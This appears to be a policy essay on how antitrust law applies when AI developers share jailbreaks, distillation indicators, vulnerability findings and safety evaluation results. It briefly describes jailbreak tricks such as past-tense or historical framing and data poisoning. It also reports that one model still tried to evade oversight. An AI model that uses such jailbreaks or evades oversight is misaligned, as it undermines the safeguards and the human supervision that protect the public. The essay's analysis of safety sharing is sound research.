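The Forum announced its information-sharing agreement on March 28, 2025. All its members signed: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the members' experts and lawyers had spent the previous year defining what the companies could share and setting up legal protections. The agreement is voluntary and covers three categories:

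- Vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks and "data poisoning", in which someone corrupts a model's training data to change how it behaves.
- Threats, meaning attempts to get into a model or manipulate it without permission, including who is behind them and how they work.
- Capabilities of concern, such as an ability to help with biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks or act autonomously.

The vulnerabilities and threats have clear counterparts in the EPRI and TruSTAR programs, but the capabilities do not, because they concern what the developers' own products can do.

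The members also agreed to share only with one another, and only about serious risks to national security and public safety. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) adds nine permitted uses, most of them expressly for safety or security. A developer that receives a jailbreak may use it to test its own model, improve its filters or create training data that closes a known safety gap.

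EPRI and TruSTAR relied mainly on limiting what members could tell one another, so the limits on use are an extra safeguard. Those limits work well for a file of prompts, which a company can keep on its security team's computers, but less well for a fact such as a competitor's release date, because an employee who has read it will still know it at the next meeting about prices.

The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, reports that members have shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and "enhanced safety protocols". They have also used the agreement to develop test data and guidance for "dual-use" prompts, which could serve either legitimate research or an attack. The Forum credits the exchange with concrete improvements in its members' security, but neither this update nor the May paper gives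 the number of items shared or an example of a flaw a member fixed.

The 2014 reasoning applies well to a collection of jailbreaks. Suppose a developer shares 500 prompts that get past its filter. Its rivals can test their own filters against those prompts without learning anything about the developer's prices or plans. The reasoning applies less clearly to the safety protocols, because sharing a detailed design for a better filter could raise the copying problem.

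The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market advocacy group, takes a more cautious view in *CEI Comments on Collaboration Guidelines Request for Information*. It told the agencies that the 2014 Statement focuses on technical data such as network addresses, and so does not adequately cover jailbreaks and the other flaws on the Forum's list. The agencies have never said that their conclusion extends to jailbreaks, but their reasons depended on what a competitor could do with the information, and in this respect a jailbreak is much like a malware signature.

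### Tracing companies that copy a model

Developers often distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. In adversarial distillation, a company distills a competitor's model in breach of the competitor's terms.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to distill its Claude models through more than 16 million exchanges.

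| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Abilities it tried to copy |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, and grading answers for use in training |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, use of software tools, coding, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and use of software tools |

These totals average only about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer might reach, so a campaign is hard to detect from a single account. Anthropic found the campaigns by looking for patterns across accounts, such as shared payment methods, synchronized timing, and tens of thousands of variations on one prompt. In some cases, other companies had seen the same people on their own platforms, which helped Anthropic identify them.

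A strong practical argument for sharing is that each developer can see only part of a campaign. If a campaign spreads 3,000 accounts evenly over three developers, each developer sees only 1,000. Anthropic said in February 2026 that it was giving technical indicators to other AI developers, cloud companies and the authorities. On April 6, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the three companies were sharing information through the Forum to detect attempts to copy their models.

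The companies were reportedly unsure how much of this the law allowed. Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, testified that members had taken "a fairly conservative approach under antitrust law" even when discussing how to identify distillation. According to Just Security, he said they had not discussed how to counter it. Employees of leading developers also often cite their lawyers' antitrust worries in off-the-record meetings. These remarks are hard to check, and companies that want an exemption have a reason to emphasize their fear of lawsuits. But courts have drawn a distinction like Meserole's between identifying distillation and countering it, so the caution was probably not just a pretext.

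### How well the 2014 reasoning fits

Much of this data looks like cyber threat information. Suppose 300 accounts use the same payment card and send versions of one prompt every two seconds from the same group of network addresses. A developer can share the addresses, timing and wording with its rivals, who can search their own records for matches without learning what the developer charges or plans to release.

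One difference from cyber threat sharing is that hashes are less useful here, because changing one word of a prompt changes its hash, and the copiers send many variations. The developers therefore need to describe patterns of behavior, which takes more judgment than comparing hashes.

The records may also include information about ordinary customers. Distillers often buy access through proxy services, which resell it through networks of fake accounts. Anthropic found one such network that ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of ordinary customers. A list of those accounts is partly a customer list, which the exemption in the 2015 Act does not cover. Developers can reduce this problem by sharing the network's technical traits without the names or spending of the people who use it.

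A bigger difference is that the supposed attackers are competitors. A bank that reports a virus reveals nothing about another bank's products. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training, and checked the timing against MiniMax's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. A developer watching such traffic can see which abilities a competitor is working on and perhaps estimate when its next model will arrive.

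If that developer tells two others, three companies know something about a fourth company's unreleased product. Sharing this information is less likely to lead to coordinated prices than sharing their own plans, because none of the three learns how the other two will respond. They might compete harder because they expect a new rival. The greater danger is that they use the information together to keep the rival out.

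The harm they want to prevent is also partly lost sales. Unlike stopping a computer virus, preventing that harm can deprive customers of a lower price. Suppose a developer charges $10 for a unit of coding work, and a competitor uses a distilled model to sell similar work for $2. A customer who needs 100 units a month saves $800 by switching. If the developers prevent the copying, the customer loses that saving, at least until someone else offers a cheap model.

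This doesn't make the sharing illegal. Developers will invest less in new abilities if competitors can copy them cheaply, which harms competition in innovation. Anthropic mainly emphasizes that distilled models are unlikely to keep the safeguards that stop people from using the originals to develop weapons. This may matter more for the public, but the loss of innovation is probably the stronger argument in an antitrust case, because courts may refuse to weigh safety against a loss of competition.

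The agencies' first step was easier in 2014 because they could assume that companies sharing threat data were almost always protecting their networks. In a distillation case, an enforcer would have to ask how far the developers were protecting the public, their investments or their prices.

Developers can make their purpose clearer by focusing on methods that many kinds of attacker use. Helen Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher, recommended to the Senate Judiciary Committee that efforts against distillation focus on measures that also help with other threats, such as sharing threat intelligence and helping companies monitor misuse. A warning about a proxy service that sells fake accounts to both hackers and AI developers fits the 2014 reasoning better than a file on one competitor.

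### Where sharing ends and a boycott begins

Two Supreme Court cases distinguish telling competitors about a dishonest customer from agreeing to punish one. In *Cement Manufacturers' Protective Association v. United States* (1925), contractors could reserve cement at a fixed price for a particular job. When prices rose, some claimed more than the job needed. The manufacturers exchanged details of these contracts to catch the fraud, and the Court found this lawful. It also allowed them to exchange lists of customers who had not paid on time, because there was no evidence that they had agreed on whom to give credit.

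In *Fashion Originators' Guild of America v. FTC* (1941), dress designers agreed not to sell to shops that stocked copies of their designs. The Court held the boycott unlawful and added that the designers could not justify it by showing that copying was illegal under state law. AI developers who jointly cut off a company for copying their models would have a similar problem, even if the company had clearly broken their terms.

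Courts have since become more willing to consider the reasons for a boycott. They now reserve per se condemnation mainly for cases such as companies with market power denying a competitor something it needs to compete. Three leading AI developers that cut off a smaller one might fit that description, although the smaller company could still train a model without their outputs.

For three developers, A, B and C, the line runs roughly as follows:

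| What the developers do | Likely antitrust view |
|---|---|
| A sends B and C the addresses and prompt patterns from a campaign, and each checks its own records | Sharing data, much like a malware signature |
| A adds that it has closed the accounts | Still sharing data, but closer to an invitation to do the same |
| B replies that it will close its accounts if C does too | Strong evidence of an agreement |
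| All three promise to ban everyone on a shared list | A boycott |
| All three promise to sell their next models only to approved customers, so that nobody can copy them | Possibly an agreement to restrict output |

Similar decisions don't prove an agreement. If each developer's terms already forbid the copying, each has its own reason to close the accounts. Anthropic also does not sell Claude in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere. To keep their decisions separate, developers can each set their own standard of proof, record why they closed an account and hear the customer's appeal.

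Automation makes this separation harder to maintain. Letting software automatically block a malicious address from a threat feed is uncontroversial. But if AI developers set their systems to ban every account on a shared list, they would in effect have agreed in advance to act on one another's accusations. An innocent American startup that used the same proxy service as a listed account could lose access to all the leading models in one afternoon. It would be a more sympathetic plaintiff than a company that had opened thousands of fake accounts.

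A developer that acts alone may achieve little, though. If one developer closes a distiller's accounts, the distiller can copy another developer's model instead. Just Security makes the same point about releases: if several companies have comparable new models, access to any one of them may be enough. Developers could delay copying if they all limited their new models to trusted customers at first, but Just Security warns that this might count as an output restriction and be illegal per se.

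The Trump administration has promised to help companies coordinate against distillation, so a federal antitrust case seems unlikely for now. The promise does not bind private plaintiffs. The bill before the U.S. Senate would let developers share information about distillation by a few named countries without telling the government first, but they would have to notify the Department of Justice before jointly limiting a model's release or use. The bill expressly excludes boycotts from its exemption for sharing information, but not from its provision on joint limits. Developers might argue that this lets them jointly cut off a distiller after giving notice.

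### What Project Glasswing shares

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on April 7, 2026. It had built a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and it did not want to release the model before software makers could repair their products. According to the Boston Global Forum, the launch partners included Google, Microsoft, Apple, Amazon's cloud business, the network equipment maker Cisco, the security company CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. The project had about 50 partners by late May, and the Cloud Security Alliance reports that the project later added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries.

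The partners mostly search their own software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first month. Cloudflare, which provides security and other services for websites, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious. A company can find and repair a flaw in its own product without telling a competitor anything, so this part of the program involves almost no information exchange.

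Anthropic itself uses Mythos to search open-source software. By May 22, the model had identified 23,019 possible flaws in more than 1,000 projects and rated 6,202 of them as serious. Reviewers had checked 1,752 of the serious ones and found that 90.6% were real. One was in wolfSSL, an encryption library that billions of devices use. It would have let an attacker set up a fake bank website that looked genuine to visitors.

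Anthropic reports these flaws to the software's maintainers, who normally have 90 days to repair a flaw before details become public. This is very similar to EPRI's plan for flaws in power equipment. The partners' competitors also benefit if they use the same software. The reports describe a defect, not anyone's prices or plans, and the 2015 Act expressly lets companies share information about security vulnerabilities.

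The partners also share methods with one another, including written instructions that help the model search code. Anthropic has since offered these tools to other qualifying customers' security teams, and Cisco has published the specification for its own system. These methods are technical, and a company can't easily use them to raise prices.

The program's early secrecy was harder to defend. According to Quartz (2026), partners originally had to keep their findings inside the program. If a partner found a flaw in code that a competitor outside the program also used, the competitor might have had to wait for the warning. In May, Anthropic changed the terms so that partners could share findings, tools and code with regulators, industry groups, software maintainers and the public, as long as they did so responsibly.

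Anthropic said the partners had asked for confidentiality because they feared exposing sensitive findings and attracting attackers. ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws* quotes a spokesperson as saying that the protections were in the partners' signed agreements. It would matter legally whether each partner asked for secrecy to protect itself or competitors agreed to keep useful warnings from others.

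Repair is the slowest part of the process. Anthropic had reported about 530 serious open-source flaws by May 22, and maintainers had fixed 75 of them. After five months, the security company VulnCheck found that maintainers had fixed only 202, or 0.8%, of the program's findings. Slow repair gives Anthropic a good reason to keep unfixed flaws secret. It also means a partner with its own engineers can benefit from the model much sooner than users of open-source software that a few volunteers maintain.

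### Access to the model as a commercial advantage

Madhavi Singh, writing for the competition policy site ProMarket, argues that Glasswing risks violating Section 1 of the Sherman Act, partly because about 40 powerful companies were sharing technical data and best practices in private. She thinks this might lead them to behave alike in ways that suppress competition from outsiders.

This part of Singh's argument is fairly weak when applied to software flaws. The Department of Justice treats information exchange as a possible violation in itself, as the Agri Stats case showed, but that case concerned prices, costs and output. Singh identifies no comparable information that the partners exchanged. Her concern about best practices is more plausible if they become an industry standard that small companies can't afford to meet.

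Her argument about access is stronger. Google could use Mythos to secure its browser while competing browser makers could not. CrowdStrike had access, but smaller security companies did not. If the partners had agreed to exclude these competitors, a court might treat the agreement as a boycott. Singh also points out that it was unclear how Anthropic decided which companies operated critical infrastructure. Google was a partner, for example, but OpenAI, Meta and Oracle were not.

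Early access to Mythos could give a company an advantage over its competitors. Several partners told Anthropic that they were finding flaws more than ten times as fast as before. Suppose two browsers each have 300 serious flaws, and their makers normally find 30 a month. At ten times that rate, a maker with Mythos would find all 300 in one month. If its competitor got the model after six months, it would have found only 180 by then. Banks and governments that choose browsers for their security would have a reason to switch in the meantime, and they might not switch back.

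The 2014 Statement doesn't help with this problem, because the agencies considered what companies might do with shared information, not who received a useful product. The 2015 Act goes slightly further, because its exemption covers "assistance", which might include lending someone a model to find flaws, but the exemption does not cover a boycott. Neither document addresses the advantage one customer gains over another when a supplier chooses between them.

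The best legal reply to Singh is that Anthropic may have chosen its partners alone. Section 1 requires an agreement, and a company can generally decide whom to sell to. Each partner did sign a contract with Anthropic, but courts normally judge contracts between a supplier and a customer under the rule of reason. Singh refers to a "collective decision" to exclude outsiders, but she offers no evidence that the partners took part in one. Her argument would be much stronger if Anthropic had agreed to a request from Google to keep out a competing browser maker.

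A plaintiff would also have to show harm to competition, not only to an excluded company. Users benefit when Google repairs its browser, even if other browser makers don't get the same help. Harm to competition would come later, if competitors lost so many customers that Google could offer a worse product or charge advertisers more. This is less likely if those competitors get a similar model within a few months, as Anthropic expected.

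Some critics doubt that the advantage was large, but testing by the UK's AI Security Institute suggests that Mythos did have a real lead that spring. It was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated cyberattacks from start to finish. Mozilla also found more than ten times as many flaws in its Firefox browser with Mythos as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model, though that comparison did not include other companies' models. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier rejects the claim that Mythos finds flaws better than other models. If he is right, excluded companies could have used a competing product.

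Anthropic's motives would matter too. Lee, in *Anthropic's Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI*, describes a suspicion that the company limited access because it lacked the computing power to serve everyone. Anthropic has said its only motive was safety. Neither motive would be anticompetitive. A shortage of computing power is an ordinary reason to limit sales, although it would weaken the claim that security required the restriction.

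To address the legal uncertainty, the Competitive Enterprise Institute wants the agencies to create a safe harbor for AI security work. It cites Singh's warning in support and does not argue that she is wrong. Singh would prefer the Department of Justice to examine this particular program through a business review letter. The Department could then limit how long the exclusive access lasted and check that partners used the model only for security. She notes that it reviewed medical supply arrangements quickly during the COVID-19 pandemic. But Anthropic could not easily have obtained a letter before the launch, because the Department did not reopen its review program until July.

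Anthropic could reduce the problem without a letter by offering access to all makers of the same kind of product at the same time. If it admits one browser maker, it could admit the others on equal terms, as EPRI did with utilities. But Mythos can exploit flaws as well as find them, so each new user adds to the risk that an attacker gets hold of it. That risk would justify strict security checks for applicants, but not making a competitor that passed them wait.

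Glasswing also let some competitors use an unreleased Anthropic product. Google and Amazon develop their own AI models, and their engineers could learn in detail how well Mythos wrote and analyzed code. Limits on how they use the model do not undo what they learn about it. The disclosure matters less because Anthropic published many of Mythos's results itself, but a developer that offered similar access in secret would reveal much more to its competitors than a list of software flaws.

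### Plans for a government-backed exchange

A wider exchange could reduce the advantages of belonging to a small private group. In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan called for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center, or AI-ISAC, modeled on the centers other industries use. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the plan gave the job of creating it to the White House's cyber director, the Department of Homeland Security, and the Commerce Department's center for AI standards.

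Progress has been slow. In February 2026, a senior CISA official described the center as the subject of an "ongoing policy dialogue" and did not know when it would be ready, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). Singh still described it as a plan that spring. IT-ISAC, the information technology industry's center, has argued against building a new one. Its *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* recommends using the existing centers, which would save time and also preserve their role.

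In July 2026, the administration announced a separate group in which AI developers and providers of essential services would share information about software vulnerabilities and avoid duplicating one another's work. Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) reports that the group includes developers of open-source AI models, although the government did not name them. Most of the exchange is easier to defend under antitrust law because members such as hospitals or power companies would be potential victims of attacks, not competitors of the AI developers.

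CISA, which runs the government's existing threat feed, has had no visible part in the White House's new AI task force. Experts worry that the task force could struggle to work with critical infrastructure operators without the agency, Geller reports in *As the White House touts its AI task force* (2026). On November 12, the task force discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026).

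Government sponsorship would not by itself exempt an AI-ISAC's members from antitrust law. They would still depend on the 2015 Act for statutory protection, and on the 2014 reasoning for anything outside the Act's definitions. The center could help by admitting small developers and passing on warnings without the sender's name. It could tell every developer about a network of fake accounts, but each developer would still have to decide alone whether to close the accounts.

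## Evaluation results: the joint tests by OpenAI and Anthropic

Evaluation results are the AI safety information least like malware signatures because they describe a developer's product, whereas a list of fake accounts describes the people who opened them. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models and published the results. The exercise raised few antitrust problems, mainly because the models were already on sale. A warning about an unreleased model would be much harder to defend with the 2014 reasoning.

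### What changed hands in 2025

OpenAI tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. According to OpenAI (2025), each company ran its internal safety tests on the other's models, and OpenAI reached the Claude models through a public API, the connection that customers' software uses. Both companies relaxed some safeguards outside the models, because a filter that blocks a dangerous question also stops a tester from seeing how the model would answer it.

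The last finding in this table comes from Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025), and the others come from OpenAI.

| Finding | Use for safety | Use in competition |
|---|---|---|
| Claude models sometimes answered harmful questions put in the past tense, which o3 resisted better | Any developer can try the trick on its own models | Small |
| Claude models refused up to 70% of questions in tests for false statements | Shows that a model can avoid errors by declining to answer | A rival can advertise that its models answer more often |
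| Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all scored perfectly on keeping a password secret | Confirms a defense | Very small |
| GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing than o3 to help with misuse, such as making drugs | Tells OpenAI what to fix | A rival can advertise that its models are safer |

The first finding is attack data. In one example, o4-mini explained how to deceive a health inspector when asked how restaurant owners had done it in the past. The technique works on several companies' models, and sharing it reveals nothing about any company's plans. The second finding is closer to a product review, since customers may look for another model if theirs answers only three of ten questions.

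A determined customer could have found out most of what each company learned. The main exception was how the models behaved with the outer safeguards relaxed. By comparing those answers with what an ordinary customer gets, a rival could estimate how much of a product's safety depends on its filters and how much on the model's training. That reveals something about how the product works, but the companies published the results, so their customers and smaller competitors could read them too. In the Agri Stats case, by contrast, the meat processors had information that their customers could not buy.

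The results were also becoming outdated by the time they appeared. OpenAI launched GPT-5 in early August and published its report on August 27. Advance notice of that launch would have been far more useful to Anthropic than GPT-4o's test scores.

Felstead suggests that the companies may have left out unreleased models for fear of attracting regulators' attention. Ordinary commercial secrecy would explain the choice equally well. The two companies remained wary of each other. Techzine reports that Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's special access soon after the tests because of a dispute over its terms of use, though both companies said the dispute was unrelated to the tests.

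### The second test, which the companies abandoned

The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* reports that the two companies later came close to formally repeating their joint tests. A summary on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, *OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, gives the terms the companies and their lawyers discussed in 2026. The agreement would have been legally binding and would have given each company API access to the other's commercial models, but not to its unreleased ones. Each company would have promised not to keep the other's data.

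*OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that the deal reached the contract stage before the companies dropped it "for unknown reasons". Ehsan, who writes for an investment site, offers several possible explanations, none of them antitrust law. Testing shows a rival a model's abilities, safeguards and failures. It also produces answers that the rival could use for distillation. And if a rival warns a developer in writing about a danger, the developer releases the model anyway, and someone is hurt, the warning becomes evidence against the developer.

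The distillation worry is probably the weakest of these, at least for tests like those of 2025. In one of them, OpenAI asked each model 60 forbidden questions in roughly 20 ways each, about 1,200 prompts in total. The smallest of the three distillation campaigns Anthropic described involved more than 150,000 exchanges. The liability worry is more serious, and an antitrust exemption would not address it, because the plaintiffs would be accident victims rather than overcharged customers.

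In July 2026, Elon Musk, whose own company develops AI models, proposed going further by having leading developers review one another's models before release, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez, in *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*. There appears to be no public record of OpenAI and Anthropic testing each other's unreleased models. The nearest equivalent is Project Glasswing, in which Google and Amazon used an unreleased Anthropic model to find flaws in software, not to test the model.

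Earlier testing has become more urgent. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported that more than two dozen sources thought the gap between AI's power and human control was widening dangerously fast. If they are right, a test that starts after launch will produce its most important findings too late.

Developers have so far preferred to give early access to outsiders who don't compete with them. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it would let outside groups assess its models during training (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*). But *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over evaluators' publications because they worried about trade secrets.

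AI developers' efforts to keep some evaluation results unpublished matter for antitrust because they suggest that those results would be useful to a competitor. In 1998, by contrast, Klein was relaxed about Year 2000 test results partly because software suppliers seemed likely to advertise them. Useful information doesn't necessarily harm competition, but the developers' behavior makes it hard to argue that all evaluation results are merely technical.

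### Why safety findings reveal so much about the product

A test for a dangerous ability can also indicate how useful a model is. A model that answers more questions about how toxins affect the body is probably also more useful to a company that develops medicines. If a developer reports that its next model scores 65% on such a test, up from 20% for the last one, its rivals learn that the model is more dangerous and can infer that it is better at biology.

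Safeguards affect what a product costs and how it feels to use. A filter that reads every answer before the customer sees it uses extra computing power and makes the customer wait. If a developer tells its rivals how well the filter works, they learn about the product's safety, but if it also tells them how much the filter slows the model down, they learn how fast the product will be.

A training method can improve both safety and the product. OpenAI concluded from the 2025 tests that "reasoning", in which a model works through a problem before it answers, is useful for both general ability and safety. It also described GPT-5 as substantially less likely than earlier models to invent facts or flatter users. A law firm would pay more for a model that invents fewer court cases, so a method for reducing such errors is both a safety technique and a valuable trade secret.

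Even the date of a finding can help rivals predict when a model will launch. Suppose a developer released its last three models five, six and seven weeks after finishing weapons tests on them. If it tells rivals that it finished the same tests on a new model on March 1, they can expect the launch between April 5 and April 19. The date matters because the companies compete so closely. According to Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026), the generative AI boom might not have come so quickly without the intense rivalry between Anthropic and OpenAI.

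Developers also compete on safety. VentureBeat presented the 2025 results as a way for businesses to choose between models. Since then, comparing models on safety has become much easier. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* has published safety reports on 78 models. A single attempt to get help with chemical weapons got past the safeguards of Google's Gemini 4 Neon 5.7% of the time, compared with 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. In December 2026, Artificial Analysis published a second public ranking in *Toward a safer future*. It measures how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones, and is meant to help customers choose.

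Antitrust law protects competition on quality as well as on price, so sharing safety findings could cause harm even if prices don't change. Suppose attackers get past the safeguards of developer A's next model in 2% of attempts, and A plans to spend $3 million to reduce this to 1%. As far as A knows, competitor B's next model could also reach 1%. Then B tells A privately that its model is stuck at 6%. A will now win the customers who care most about safety without spending anything, so it postpones the work, and attackers succeed twice as often against its model as they would have without the exchange.

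The opposite can also happen, because if A told B about its 2%, B might work harder to catch up. The danger is greatest when the leader learns how far behind the others are. The leader can also learn this from a public ranking, but that usually appears once the models are on sale, when customers can use the same figures to demand something better.

### One message, field by field

Suppose that in September a developer sends its four main rivals this message: "Our unreleased model's score on a weapons-knowledge test has risen from 20% to 65% since March. We are delaying launch by six weeks to add a filter that raises running costs by 8%."

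In the 2014 Statement, the agencies began by considering the purpose of the information sharing. Warning rivals that their next models might help someone build a weapon is a very good purpose, but the question of purpose applies to each part of the message separately. An enforcer could accept that the developer mentioned the test to protect the public and still ask why it mentioned its costs.

The second step concerns the information. Here the message divides into eight fields:

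| Field | How it protects others | What it reveals about the sender | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Our" | Rivals can trust the warning and ask questions | Ties every other field to one company | Both |
| "unreleased model" | Shows that the danger is coming with the next generation | A new product exists | Both |
| "from 20% to 65%" | Shows how serious the danger is | How much better the product has become | Both |
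| "on a weapons-knowledge test" | Tells rivals what to test for | Almost nothing | Protects |
| "since March" | Shows how soon rivals may face the same problem | How fast the sender is improving its models | Both |
| "delaying launch six weeks" | May relieve the pressure to rush | When the product will go on sale | Mainly plans |
| "to add a filter" | Suggests a remedy | A feature of the product | Both |
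| "raises running costs 8%" | Shows roughly what the remedy costs | The sender's costs | Mainly costs |

Only one field protects others while revealing almost nothing, whereas a malware report might have eight. Under the 2014 Statement, the technical nature of the data usually settles most of the question. It doesn't here, so the analysis has to go on to the third step, which is to consider what rivals could do with the information.

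The score and the starting month together give the rate of improvement. A rise of 45 points in six months is 7.5 points a month. A rival whose own model scores 20% can work out that it may have about six months to build a filter, which is the purpose of a useful warning. It can also work out that the sender's models are improving quickly. This might frighten the rival into working faster, which would be good for competition, or it might persuade a rival with a better model that it can slow down. No rule about technical data can separate these uses, because they depend on the same two numbers.

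Including the delay is harder to justify. The best argument for it is that a rival may be cutting its own tests short to launch first. If the rival learns that it has six extra weeks, it can test properly, which would improve safety. But it could just as easily use the six weeks to put off a price cut. Felstead gives projected release dates as an example of commercially sensitive material that could soften competition. Klein's condition in the EPRI letter, which ruled out discussing future product innovation, would probably exclude the delay too.

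If the rival replies that it will also wait six weeks, the two companies may have agreed to delay their releases. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) describes a suit in which four consumers already allege this kind of agreement.

The 8% cost increase is the most conventional antitrust problem in the message. Suppose each developer spends $5 to run its model for a certain amount of work and charges $8 for it. The filter raises the sender's cost to $5.40. A rival that needs a similar filter would normally hesitate to pass the extra 40 cents on to its customers, because another developer might have found a cheaper filter and could keep its price at $8. Once the rival knows that the sender's cost has risen by the same amount, it can charge $8.40 with less fear of losing business. Customers may end up paying the whole cost of the filter, even though the developers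 have promised each other nothing.

Congress has treated cost data with suspicion in a related law. As Felstead explains, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 lets courts judge joint research ventures by their actual effects instead of condemning them per se. But the Act's definition of a venture excludes exchanges of cost information that the venture doesn't reasonably require. A group jointly designing a cheaper filter might need to know what the current one costs, while a group only warning its members about a danger would not.

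None of this makes the message illegal. A court would apply the rule of reason and might well decide that one honest warning did no measurable harm. A monthly exchange of such messages would be much riskier, because it would have most of the features that worried the Department of Justice in the Agri Stats case.

### The same warning with less in it

The developer could send this message instead, through an intermediary such as the Frontier Model Forum:

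> Newly trained models may answer questions about weapons far better than models now on sale. Developers should run the attached test before giving anyone access to a new model. A score above 50% calls for extra safeguards. Filters that check both the question and the answer can stop most dangerous replies, and the attached note lists what they should look for.

This version keeps the test, the danger and the remedy but leaves out the sender, the score, the pace of improvement, the delay and the cost. A rival could still guess that someone has a model that performs well on the test, but would not know whose it was, how well it did or when it would go on sale. The agencies' 2014 reasoning fits this version fairly well, because a recipient can do little with it except test its own model and build a filter. The 2015 Act probably still doesn't cover it, since the danger is to people rather than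 computer systems.

Some of the information the developer removed had little protective value. Each rival can measure a filter's cost on its own system, which would be more useful to it than the sender's 8% figure. Omitting the launch delay matters only to a rival that is rushing, and that rival should finish its tests whatever the sender does.

The missing score is a more serious loss. "May answer far better" sounds like many other warnings, so a busy team might leave the test until next month, whereas a jump from 20% to 65% is much harder to ignore. Without the starting month, rivals also can't estimate how long they have. Because they don't know who sent the warning, they can't easily ask what kinds of questions the model had learned to answer.

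The developer could recover part of this by adding that at least one model in development has passed 50%. The other developers would then know that the worry is based on an actual result, but not whether the score is 51% or 95%. In a group of only five, they might still guess whose model it was.

An independent evaluator could recover more, because the developer could give it the exact figures and it could tell the other developers that it had checked the warning and considered it urgent. They would then have a good reason to act without seeing the score. OpenAI named the US and UK governments' AI testing bodies as examples of independent evaluators that are particularly valuable to the field. But the rivals would have to trust the evaluator's judgment, and the developer would have to let it share its conclusion. If developers control what evaluators may publish, as Stan reports they have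 tried to, they could also delay a warning that embarrassed them.

Stripping down the message also delays it, because someone who understands both weapons tests and antitrust law has to decide what to remove. A company can prepare by agreeing on a standard form with spaces for the test and the remedy but none for dates or costs.

### Publication and faster innovation

One could object that these precautions are excessive because developers already publish much of this information in system cards, the documents in which they describe a new model's tests and risks. Another objection is that sharing safety findings speeds up innovation, which antitrust law is supposed to encourage.

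The first objection is largely correct about models already on sale. Whenever OpenAI releases a model, it publishes results for some of the tests it used in 2025. Companies sometimes publish unflattering findings too. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI says Astra beats Anthropic. Read the caveat underneath* that OpenAI claimed to have overtaken Anthropic when it launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, but also disclosed that the model still tried to evade oversight. Outsiders also publish findings. Anthropic describes research that compared models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI in more than 300,000 scenarios and found that they often responded very differently.

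But the objection doesn't apply to the invented message, because the developer sent it before the launch. Suppose the system card will appear in ten weeks. Until then, five developers know the evaluation score and their customers don't. A bank about to sign a two-year contract with one of them might have waited for the new model if it had known. The early warning is valuable because the information isn't public yet, so its defenders can't also defend it by saying the information will be public later. The system card also wouldn't make sharing the delay and the 8% harmless, unless the developer planned to publish those too.

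The 2025 tests provide some support for the innovation argument. OpenAI found a weakness in its own tests when it ran them on unfamiliar models. Its automatic grader often counted a polite redirection as a failure, and did so more often with the Claude models than with OpenAI's own. Researchers then read the answers themselves and concluded that grading errors caused most of the apparent gap between the Claude models and OpenAI's reasoning models on that test. A company that tested only its own models might have taken longer to notice these errors.

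The effect on OpenAI's products is less clear. OpenAI wrote that Anthropic had found several areas for improvement, but that OpenAI was already working on most of them. It also valued some unusual scenarios that its own tests didn't cover, such as whistleblowing. This sounds more like a useful second opinion than a source of major innovation, and OpenAI had good reason to describe the exercise generously. GPT-5's improvements are weak evidence either way, because OpenAI attributed them partly to one of its own training techniques.

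Whether sharing helps innovation probably depends on what the companies share. If they exchange tests and examples of failure, each still has to find its own solution, and the one that finds the best can win customers with it. If they exchange solutions, every model may become safer sooner, but the copying problem arises. In the 2025 exercise, the companies mostly shared tests and examples of failure. In the invented message, rivals given the score and the filter's general description would also have to find their own solution, but rivals given the filter's full design would not.

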